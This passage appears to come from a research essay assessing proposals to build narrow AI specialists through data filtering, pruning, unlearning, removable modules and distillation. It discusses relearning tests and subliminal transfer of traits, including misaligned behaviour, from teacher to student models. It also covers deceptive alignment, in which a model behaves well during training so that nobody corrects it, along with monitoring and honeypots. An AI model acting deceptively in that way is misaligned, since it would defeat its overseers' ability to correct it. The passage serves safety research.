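A stronger learner would also learn more from each filtering mistake. The 500 remaining tokens fill about a page, which is enough to name a country, a company and a year. Rathi and Radford have the same worry about ordinary models. Filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they suggest that the trend could reverse if much more capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

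### A model that should stop at 1930

A date is a sharper boundary than a subject, because in principle every document was written either before or after it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic wording.

Some later history got into the training data anyway. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

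The tools for preparing the text were another risk. Modern software for reading scanned pages tended to insert modern facts. Older software avoided this but made so many errors that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, the smaller version talked in listicles. Drexler's operators would face the same problem if they used a broadly knowledgeable AI to write or mark a specialist's lessons.

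Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. In the training examples for answering questions, each answer could use only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". They then asked several historical models about events before and after each model's cutoff. The strict score requires the correct year and some correct detail, while the relaxed score requires only the detail.

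| Events recalled (strict / relaxed, %) | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, trained to converse | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, trained on its larger set of lessons | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |

A low leak rate doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. Talkie got a strict leak score of zero on 1,025 questions, even though its developers had already found knowledge of the 1940s in it. TypewriterLM retained so little of the history it was supposed to learn that it was unlikely to leak much that it was supposed to exclude. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloguing convention. Libraries may date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes had passed the filter.

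Talkie also shows how a strict boundary can reduce performance. Levine and colleagues trained a twin with the same architecture and compute on modern web text. The twin did better on average, although the two were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. About half of the gap disappeared when they excluded questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They blame part of the remainder on poor scans.

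The developers planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 system, in the summer of 2026. In June 2026, the project's model list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, still contained only models with 13 billion parameters. Other date-bounded models are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, lists Ranke-4B (4 billion parameters) and TypewriterLM as the larger ones.

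### Working out what was withheld

A model can learn a fact even if no document states it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) examines this in forecasting tests, where a model predicts events that have already happened. If the question is whether a country would enter a recession by the end of 2023, removing every article that gives the answer isn't enough, because a 2024 article about unemployment or government borrowing may reflect what happened. The paper calls such articles bridge documents.

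It estimates leakage from suspiciously good performance:

leak = error expected from legitimate information − error observed

Operators could apply the same idea to a specialist. If a model built to design heat shields predicts text about elections better than its intended training data should allow, its training probably included some political content. Operators can't directly observe how large the prediction error should be without that content, so they have to estimate it statistically or measure it on a second model whose training data is known to be free of such content.

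*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can combine scattered hints into a fact that nobody gave them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. One distance places a city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third settles which one. Other models learned from single coin flips whether a coin was biased, or worked out the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. The models, especially the smaller ones, often failed on more complicated structures.

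The Paris model already had a lot of geographic knowledge. A learner with no prior knowledge could use the same distances to map the city's position, but could not work out that people call it Paris. This supports Drexler's argument that a learner can't deduce vocabulary or history from logic. The coin and function experiments are a bigger problem for him because they depend much less on knowledge of the world.

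Engineering data can carry this kind of information too. Drexler lists geophysics among the subjects to keep from tightly focused specialists, but a specialist in hypersonic aircraft needs a table of air pressure and density at different heights. The pressure drop Δp over a height Δh is

Δp = ρgΔh

where ρ is the average air density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the standard atmosphere that engineers use, pressure falls by about 11,450 pascals over the first 1,000 metres, and density averages about 1.168 kilograms per cubic metre. So

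g ≈ 11,450 / (1.168 × 1,000) ≈ 9.8 metres per second squared

The specialist now knows the strength of its planet's gravity, which is harmless in itself. But the operators couldn't have prevented it without removing a table the specialist needs.

Nobody knows how far a superhuman learner could take this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie has done much less. Levine and colleagues showed it several example Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new programming problem. It solved a few, always with a single simple line or a small change to an example. When given a function that shifts letters five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a long way from inventing computing, since the examples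 supplied the programming language, but the success rate is rising slowly with scale.

Designers would be wise to assume that a distilled model can derive anything closely tied by mathematics to what it was taught. Facts that depend on historical accident are much easier to withhold, provided that no documents linking them to the taught material remain in the training data.

The system's own situation falls somewhere in between. A specialist given thousands of exercises with set formats and scores could reasonably infer that somebody is training it, but would find it harder to work out who, or how they monitor it. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and about methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. This looks worthwhile, but the gaps may themselves be informative. Their filtered models still represented medical and non-medical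 text differently, and the largest ones did so almost as clearly as unfiltered models. A specialist might similarly recognise a subject its operators had kept from it.

### Where engineering has clean boundaries

The experiments removed medicine, later history and biological threats, but none removed politics or computer security from an engineering curriculum. Any ranking of engineering fields is therefore a judgement based on how much the permitted and forbidden subjects overlap.

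| Field | Boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Clean | Problems need no facts about the world |
| Optics, heat transfer, structural analysis | Fairly clean | Physical data permit some inference about nature, but names and places can go |
| Circuit layout | Fairly clean | Component data and geometric rules are enough if the lessons omit what the circuit is for |
| Computer architecture | Poor | Designers must understand memory protection and how attackers defeat it |
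| Chemical and biological engineering | Poor | Much of the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons |
| Transport and power networks | Poor | Maps, laws and people's habits are part of the design problem |

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives some support for the top row. To keep later facts out of models with a fixed cutoff date, it used a small language model to select training examples with no time-sensitive content. Most examples passed, and the paper treats mathematics and coding problems as unaffected by time. But the filter's instructions also accept the statement that React 18, a version of a web programming library, introduced a particular feature, because that fact won't go out of date. This suits the paper's purpose, but a specialist's operators would want to remove the statement, so they couldn't use the filter without changing it.

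Drexler includes computer architects among his examples of narrow but powerful specialists, which seems too optimistic. A computer architect has to learn about machines much like the one it runs on, including the faults that let a program escape its restrictions. Operators could withhold reports of particular attacks, but a strong learner could probably work out many of the weaknesses from the designs.

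## Training the specialist and removing what it does not need

Once a curriculum has passed its audit, the operators teach it to a copy of the distilled learner. They can then compress the taught specialist by secondary distillation. Nobody has a distilled learner to try this on, so researchers start from random weights or from an ordinary general model. Their experiments cover four routes to a narrow system:

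| Route | Starting point | How the system becomes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Random weights | It trains only on data from its own field |
| Distil | Random weights and a general teacher | It learns to match the teacher's outputs on the field's data |
| Prune | A general model | Developers delete parts of it and retrain the rest on the field's data |
| Build in removable parts | Random weights or a general model | Developers steer chosen knowledge into parts that they can delete later |

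Drexler's teaching step resembles the first route, except that he starts with a system that can already learn very well. Secondary distillation resembles the second route, with the taught specialist as the teacher.

Most developers of specialised models use a simpler method, fine-tuning, in which they train a general model further on data from one field (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025, *On the creation of narrow AI*). This is inexpensive, but the model keeps much of its general knowledge, and the training can change its behaviour well outside that field.

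### When narrow data is not enough

Michaud and colleagues tested the first route on an artificial task. Each input is a string of 68 ones and zeros. The first four digits are switches, and each switch has its own group of four digits among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether its group contains an odd number of ones. When all four are on, the network has to do the same for all 16 digits together.

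Of 40 networks trained on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion examples, though the successful networks had typically needed fewer than 200 million.

The simple tasks seem to supply the intermediate steps. A network can work out the answer for each group in its first layer and combine the four answers in its second, so it never has to find all 16 relevant digits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse. Of 40 such networks, 19 learned the combined task, and they took much longer.

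The "broad" data in the experiment consisted entirely of component skills of the narrow task, so the result doesn't show that a specialist needs broad knowledge of the world. A curriculum for a heat-shield specialist should therefore cover calculus and simple heat-flow problems before full designs, but the experiment gives no reason to include politics. However, real fields don't come with a list of their component skills, and operators who guess too narrowly may get a specialist that never learns the task.

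The failure also reflects how these networks learn. Algebra on ones and zeros can identify the 16 digits from fewer than 100 examples, because each example gives one equation in 64 unknowns. A learner as strong as Drexler's might find this method. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

### What a student learns from its teacher

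If narrow data isn't enough, a general model can act as teacher. In knowledge distillation, the student minimises

L = T² Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i, qᵢ is the student's, and T is the temperature that softens both. For a language model, the answers are the possible next tokens. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when student and teacher agree on every probability. Softening shrinks the resulting weight changes by a factor of roughly T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply by T² to compensate. Developers often add a second term that rewards the correct answer.

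Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and gives raw scores of 10 to "2", 5 to "3" and 2 to "7".

| Invented scores | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Probability at T = 2 | 90.9% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Probability at T = 20 | 40.8% | 31.8% | 27.4% |

At a temperature of T = 1, the student learns little except that the image is a 2. At T = 2, it also learns that the image looks more like a 3 than a 7. At T = 20, the student in effect copies the differences between the teacher's raw scores. Michaud and colleagues used a temperature of 20 for digits and 2 for language models.

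This extra detail also carries unwanted knowledge to the student. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s this way, so a narrow training set doesn't guarantee a narrow student if the teacher is broad. A teacher can also pass on traits that have no visible connection to the training data.

### Pruning a general model

Michaud and colleagues pruned a network by first estimating how much its error on the narrow task would change if they switched off each neuron. They deleted the neurons that mattered least, then trained the remaining network on the same task to recover the lost performance.

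Their first realistic test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with recognising even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and was 98.7% accurate. They tested how small a network each method could produce at 97% accuracy, and how much data the method needed. Pruning beat both distillation and training from scratch. Only pruning could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

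The second test was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and compared the pruned models with new ones trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models were substantially better. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size. The comparison also leaves out the original training of Llama-3.2-1B, so it applies to developers who already have a general model.

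After a moderate amount of recovery training, models with randomly deleted neurons predicted Python about as well as models pruned by carefully ranking their neurons. So the ranking had not found a set of "Python neurons" to keep, and there may be no such set. If Python skill is spread across the whole network, other skills probably are too, and a pruned model may keep pieces of all of them.

Neither the MNIST test nor the Python test measured skills outside the narrow domain. The small digit networks might still have been able to tell a 3 from a 7, and the pruned language models might still have known some history. The tests show that pruning makes a model smaller with little loss of performance in its domain, but they don't show that it removes the model's other skills.

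The artificial task does provide some evidence on this. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of skills, then pruned them to keep only one. They could often recover some of the other with a little training, though this varied a lot between networks. They got a cleaner result by first training on the wanted skill with an added penalty:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero, so skills that are no longer trained lose their weights. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the team could prune more heavily and couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The penalty was less useful on MNIST, where it was very sensitive to its settings, and on Llama, where it seemed less efficient than pruning and retraining.

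### Why hidden abilities survive retraining

An operator could try to train an unwanted ability away instead of deleting neurons. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested that approach under ideal conditions. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model was as bad at Korean as the English-only one.

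They then ran a relearning test, training both models on Korean for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens) at ten different learning rates and recording the best result at each point. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the clean one. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to match the same clean outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills and addition and subtraction were the wanted ones.

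The likely explanation is that many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Training that starts from the bilingual model tends to end at a nearby setting, where most of the machinery for Korean remains but doesn't affect the outputs. A few steps of training are then enough to restore the model's Korean. The randomly initialized student never had that machinery and couldn't acquire it from a teacher whose outputs showed no Korean ability.

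A clean teacher has little practical use, because anyone who has one can deploy it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a model whose unwanted ability they had suppressed by conventional unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights until it performs badly on chosen material. This needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data. Students that started from random weights relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a clean model.

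The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another method left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and that teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

These students didn't learn Korean the way Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s, probably because their teachers differed. The digit teacher could still recognise a 3, and its outputs carried that information, whereas the language teacher's outputs no longer contained much useful information about Korean. Operators who want a narrow student should therefore suppress the unwanted abilities in the teacher before distilling it.

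### Damaging a model and repairing it

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues found a cheaper compromise, which they call UNDO:

1. Unlearn: suppress the unwanted ability in the general model.
2. Noise: make a copy of the suppressed model and damage it by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Distil: train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers the wanted abilities.

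The formula for the second step is

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

N is a set of random weights like those a new network starts with, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus 0.06 times the corresponding random weight in N. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to one produces a new, randomly initialized student.

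More damage slows relearning, but the model then takes longer to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic models needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the original model.

These were small models with artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model from Google, to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It made relearning slower, but general ability fell by about 5 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Heavier damage was beyond repair with the data they used:

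| α, with no added noise | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount its developers trained it on. In the small tests, repair after damage of α = 0.6 took 20–35% of the original training data. They expect AI companies to do better because they have more compute and the original data. This is plausible but untested.

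UNDO is the closest experimental model of secondary distillation. To apply it, operators would suppress whatever the taught specialist had learned but no longer needed, then train a fresh or heavily damaged student to imitate the specialist on its tasks. However, Lee and colleagues removed only one named ability, whereas secondary distillation should remove everything outside one field, including abilities that nobody thought to name. Their students could also still learn new subjects. Drexler wants the option of removing that capacity too, which would have to be tested in a different experiment.

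### Planning for removal in advance

The fourth route is to decide where knowledge will go before the model learns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Biology articles could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

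They then measured how much further training on biology each version needed to match a model that had trained on everything:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment as well | 350 | 92 million |
| Removable weights | 350 | 92 million |

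The removable weights were as resistant as the strictest filter, and the model kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but training needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

This method also tolerates labelling errors, which are a serious weakness of filtering. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes them too. The share that leaked into other weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging because stronger models may learn more from each filtering mistake, but all of these models are tiny.

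*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 5 billion parameters with several removable modules. In the main test, the model had a core for web text, code and scientific papers, and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly in that module's subject as a model trained without data on it. A single training run replaced the five that filtering would have needed. Because each module can be switched on or off separately, that run could produce 16 combinations of modules.

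Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they trained the core by itself, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. Like Drexler's proposal, this starts with a shared learner and adds specialties afterwards, although their core had trained on 16 billion tokens and was far from empty. One add-on at a time worked about as well as filtering, but performance generally fell when they combined several. The built-in modules didn't have this problem, and they also did better when half the training data had no labels.

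The study's relearning test was mild, at about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would blur the separation.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Both of these teams trained new models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge out of existing models. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token. One of the test models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time.

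The team added eight new experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that were used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and weakened the experts they had copied. In further training, both hazardous and general text could change the router, but hazardous text could change only the new experts and general text only the old ones. The team then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of conventional unlearning to clean up what remained.

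The table gives the results for hazardous biology, measured with the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Clean-up only, applied to the original | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Clean-up done, new experts attached | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Clean-up done, new experts deleted | 32.4% | 77.2% |

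Deleting the experts from the cleaned-up model lowers the hazardous score by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9. Compared with the original model, MMLU falls by 5.2 points, because moving the knowledge had already reduced general ability. Much of that loss is in biology and health questions, which an aircraft specialist could do without.

Deletion alone also leaves a score of 62.9%, so a lot of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the original weights. Conventional unlearning had to suppress it, and suppressed knowledge tends to return. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions without life-science material. The score of the best conventionally unlearned model rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while the score of their own model rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

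But to get that result, Jin and colleagues reattached the hazardous experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. When they fine-tuned the public version directly, its score rose to 63.0%. The fine-tuning data contained little biology, so the weights must still have contained much of the recovered knowledge. They didn't try training on hazardous text to restore it, which would probably work even better.

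All three methods based on removable parts produce a generalist with a few subjects missing, whereas an aircraft specialist should have one subject and little else. Developers could put aircraft knowledge in a module and delete everything outside it, but that would remove the core, which the module depends on for language, mathematics and most of its reasoning. Removable parts will therefore be much more useful to Drexler if the core is a learner containing almost no knowledge. With today's models, they are better suited to removing a short list of dangerous subjects.

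### Old weights or a fresh student

An operator who already has a capable general model mainly has to choose between pruning it and distilling it into a new student model. Pruning takes less compute, but it reuses the old weights, which can retain abilities that don't show in the outputs. A new student should keep fewer of these hidden abilities.

This comparison draws on separate studies, and neither tested both halves of it on a language model. Michaud and colleagues measured the efficiency of pruning and distillation, but not what their Python models could do in other fields. Lee and colleagues compared hidden abilities in old and fresh weights, but deleted no neurons. Heavy pruning might destroy more hidden ability than retraining does, and in the artificial task, pruning with the added penalty permanently removed the unwanted skill.

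A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could prune one copy of a general model until it is a small Python specialist, distil another copy into a fresh student of the same size, and measure how quickly each relearns biology. Until someone does this, the fresh student is the safer choice when leftover abilities could be dangerous, provided the operators first suppress those abilities in the teacher; pruning is fine if they only want a cheaper model.

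### Testing a specialist before accepting it

Whichever route they choose, operators need a reference model that never saw the unwanted material but is otherwise as similar to the specialist as possible. For most developers, this means an expensive extra training run. Drexler's operators could instead return to the saved distilled learner and teach another copy without that material. They could then test the specialist in three steps:

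1. Measure retained performance on new problems from the specialist's field, against a threshold chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues aimed for at least 95% of the teacher's performance.
2. Measure performance outside the field, both on the subjects that the operators meant to remove and on some that nobody listed. The specialist should do no better than the reference model. Random guessing is a less reliable baseline, since test-taking skill alone can beat it.
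3. Run a relearning test. Train the specialist and the reference model on the same removed material, and count the steps each needs to reach a fixed score.

A simple measure for the third step is

relearning ratio = steps the specialist needs / steps the reference model needs

A ratio near 1 suggests that little hidden knowledge remains. With Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model as the reference, the ratio is 350/350 = 1 for their removable weights and 50/350, or about 0.14, for conventional unlearning. The reference isn't perfectly clean, since Wikipedia articles on other subjects also mention biology.

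The operators should try several kinds of retraining and judge the removal by the one that restores the capability fastest. Lee and colleagues varied the learning rate, the data format and the length of the texts. They also shrank the weights slightly before some attacks, and one rival defence that had resisted other attacks was much weaker when they did this. Jin and colleagues' results are a good reason to include training on unrelated material. The amount of training also matters, because a specialist that has not recovered the capability after half a million tokens might recover it after 50 million.

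A high ratio can also occur because compression has damaged the specialist's general ability to learn. Such a specialist will relearn everything slowly, whether or not it has hidden knowledge. Operators can check for this by teaching both models a harmless subject that is new to both. If the specialist is equally slow there, the ratio for the removed material doesn't prove much.

With a superhuman learner, even a ratio of exactly 1 may not be reassuring. Suppose the reference model can master a forbidden subject in ten steps. A specialist that also needs ten has no hidden knowledge of the subject, but anyone who can train it for ten steps can give it that knowledge. The operators would therefore have to set a minimum number of steps as well as a minimum ratio. If a specialist learned the subject in fewer steps than the minimum, they would have to remove its ability to learn, a part of secondary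 distillation that none of these studies attempted.

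## Checking whether unwanted aims or traits survive distillation

A relearning test shows what a specialist could do, but not its aims. Drexler expects distillation to remove unwanted plans without anyone having to find them, because representing a plan takes information and a learner can pass its learning tests without a plan for acting on the outside world. Distillation should also remove the facts about the world that such a plan relies on.

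Drexler also considers a system that deliberately hides a plan inside machinery that its tasks require. Removing the plan might then break the machinery. He answers that the distilling AI can instead write new, compact machinery that does the same job, and discard the needlessly complex original without having to understand it.

This works only if the distilling AI is honest. In the last Improve step, the same AI system supplies the original and writes the replacement, so a system with something to hide would be doing the rewriting. Drexler again proposes restarting from an early checkpoint, this time adding distillation steps along the way. Since the operators can't read the system, a checkpoint too weak to plan is safer than a stronger one that has only passed its tests, although they would have to repeat more development.

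### Short aims and long plans

A ten-page plan takes up about 30 kilobytes. An instruction to maximize a certain number might take only a few dozen bytes, if the learner already has a search procedure and a way to represent the number. Compression could therefore delete every stored plan but leave an aim and the search procedure for making new plans.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls a trained system an optimiser if it searches possible plans or actions for those that score well on some internal objective. He expects training to produce such systems because search is fairly simple and works in many situations. But training rewards behaviour, so the internal objective can differ from the one the trainers intended.

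Hubinger gives the example of a system trained on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. It might learn to reach the exit or to reach the arrow, and nobody could tell which during training. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, a system that had learned to reach the arrow would skilfully go there instead of to the exit. Hubinger worries most about a system that understands it is being trained. It might head for the exit during training so that nobody corrects it, then go for arrows later. He calls this deceptive alignment.

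Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, explains why selecting for short programs could make this more likely:

1. Many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple objectives.
2. The shortest program that solves a hard enough task is probably one of them.
3. Many of these optimisers would benefit from being selected, since they could pursue their own objectives later, so they would perform well in training.
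4. Most possible objectives, especially very simple ones, are not what people want.

He cautions that this does not carry over directly to real machine learning. As an objection to Drexler's proposal, the argument is weakest at its third step. To behave well for strategic reasons, a learner has to know that somebody is selecting it and that the selection will end. A nearly empty learner doesn't start with this knowledge, although it might infer some of it from its exercises and scores. The second step is harder to dismiss, because Drexler's metric is designed to find the shortest program that can do something very hard.

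### Whether the smallest circuit can have its own aims

A deceptive system has to use computing time to check whether it is still in training. Limiting computation might therefore favour systems that simply do the task. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed this as a problem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. These circuits have no loops, so every extra step needs more gates.

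Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a system that solves the problem only because doing so serves some aim of its own. He suspected that it can't. If a daemon makes good predictions because it has reasoned that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just make good predictions, without ever being able to decide otherwise.

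He couldn't prove this, partly because "daemon" has no exact definition. Another difficulty is that a daemon's parts may be tangled together, or even cryptographically scrambled. A smaller, harmless circuit might still exist, but no efficient procedure could derive it from the scrambled one. Drexler's distiller could avoid this by working from the learning tests instead of the old circuit, but it would have to solve the original design problem again.

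Hubinger's 2019 post argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive, given two assumptions. The argument goes like this:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score first searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and then runs it. The tasks might be to classify images, each with a different set of training examples.
2. Assume that for at least one task, this search finds a deceptive policy.
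3. Combine all the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of the originals at random. The large task keeps the original rewards and never switches from one original to another.
4. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the originals, so the same circuit is still the smallest that scores well enough.
5. That circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the bad task comes up.

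The pressure to be small applies to the circuit that searches for a policy, not to the policy it finds. The fastest way to find a policy may therefore produce a slow one that uses enough computation for deception.

A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. So the argument depends entirely on its two assumptions. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted the first one. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a directly written program would be faster if they had one. The smallest circuit could therefore identify which task it faces and run a good policy already built into it.

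Hubinger replied that built-in answers become impractical when there are enough tasks. For example, to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, following the slope downhill would probably work better than using an enormous table of answers. Shah agreed about the table but still expected direct rules of thumb to work better than searching for a policy.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also doesn't select the smallest circuit. A network's size and running time are fixed in advance, and training tends to favour small weights. A similar argument might work for small weights, but it would again depend on search being the most economical solution. This objection is more reassuring about today's models than about Drexler's learner, which the Improve operator would select specifically for compactness.

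Shah's objection is also stronger for a fixed specialist than for a general learner. A circuit-layout specialist gets problems of a known kind and format, so built-in methods could handle most of them. A general learner has to learn subjects that nobody has chosen yet, so it can't have all the right policies built in. Hubinger's first assumption is therefore much easier to accept for the learner. The second remains open, since nobody has shown that a nearly empty learner would find a deceptive policy while studying heat flow.

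Removing a specialist's ability to learn would prevent it from searching for new policies later, but wouldn't remove a bad policy it had learned during distillation. The specialist might also search through wing shapes as part of its job, which would make it an optimiser by Hubinger's definition. This search is harmless if its objective concerns only the wing.

### A preference hidden in numbers

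No experiment has tested for long-range aims in a nearly empty learner. The closest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, where students have picked up simpler traits that the training data did not seem to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this effect its name. They tested it as follows:

1. Take a language model and make a teacher by telling it, for instance, that it loves owls.
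2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists.
5. Ask this student about its favourite animal.

The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems.

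Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Cloud and colleagues read many examples without finding any sign of the traits, and language models used as detectors couldn't reliably find them either. An operator who checks a teacher's technical output line by line could therefore miss such traits too.

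The effect varies a lot between models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed it in a Qwen model and, more weakly, in a Gemma model, but found almost no effect in Ministral 8B. Qwen students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control students. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals.

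They also replaced the numbers with chess moves, which are closer to the technical content that an engineering specialist would exchange. The effect was generally weaker but did not disappear. When they shortened the numbers from three digits to one, the effect became stronger. This result suggests that a narrow output format won't keep traits out, though it may be useful for other reasons.

More complicated traits are harder to pass on this way. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports that teachers given their trait by a prompt passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed to pass on the belief that AI is superior to humans. This is encouraging, since a long-range aim is more complicated than a favourite animal. But the paper presents these failures as the reason for building a stronger method, so they don't show the limit of what a teacher can pass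 on.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher slightly. If the student takes one small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the training data.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse the same process in a form that makes the reason easier to see. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that shows how small changes in the weights affect the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

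s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. To check whether s points the same way as d, multiply the two together:

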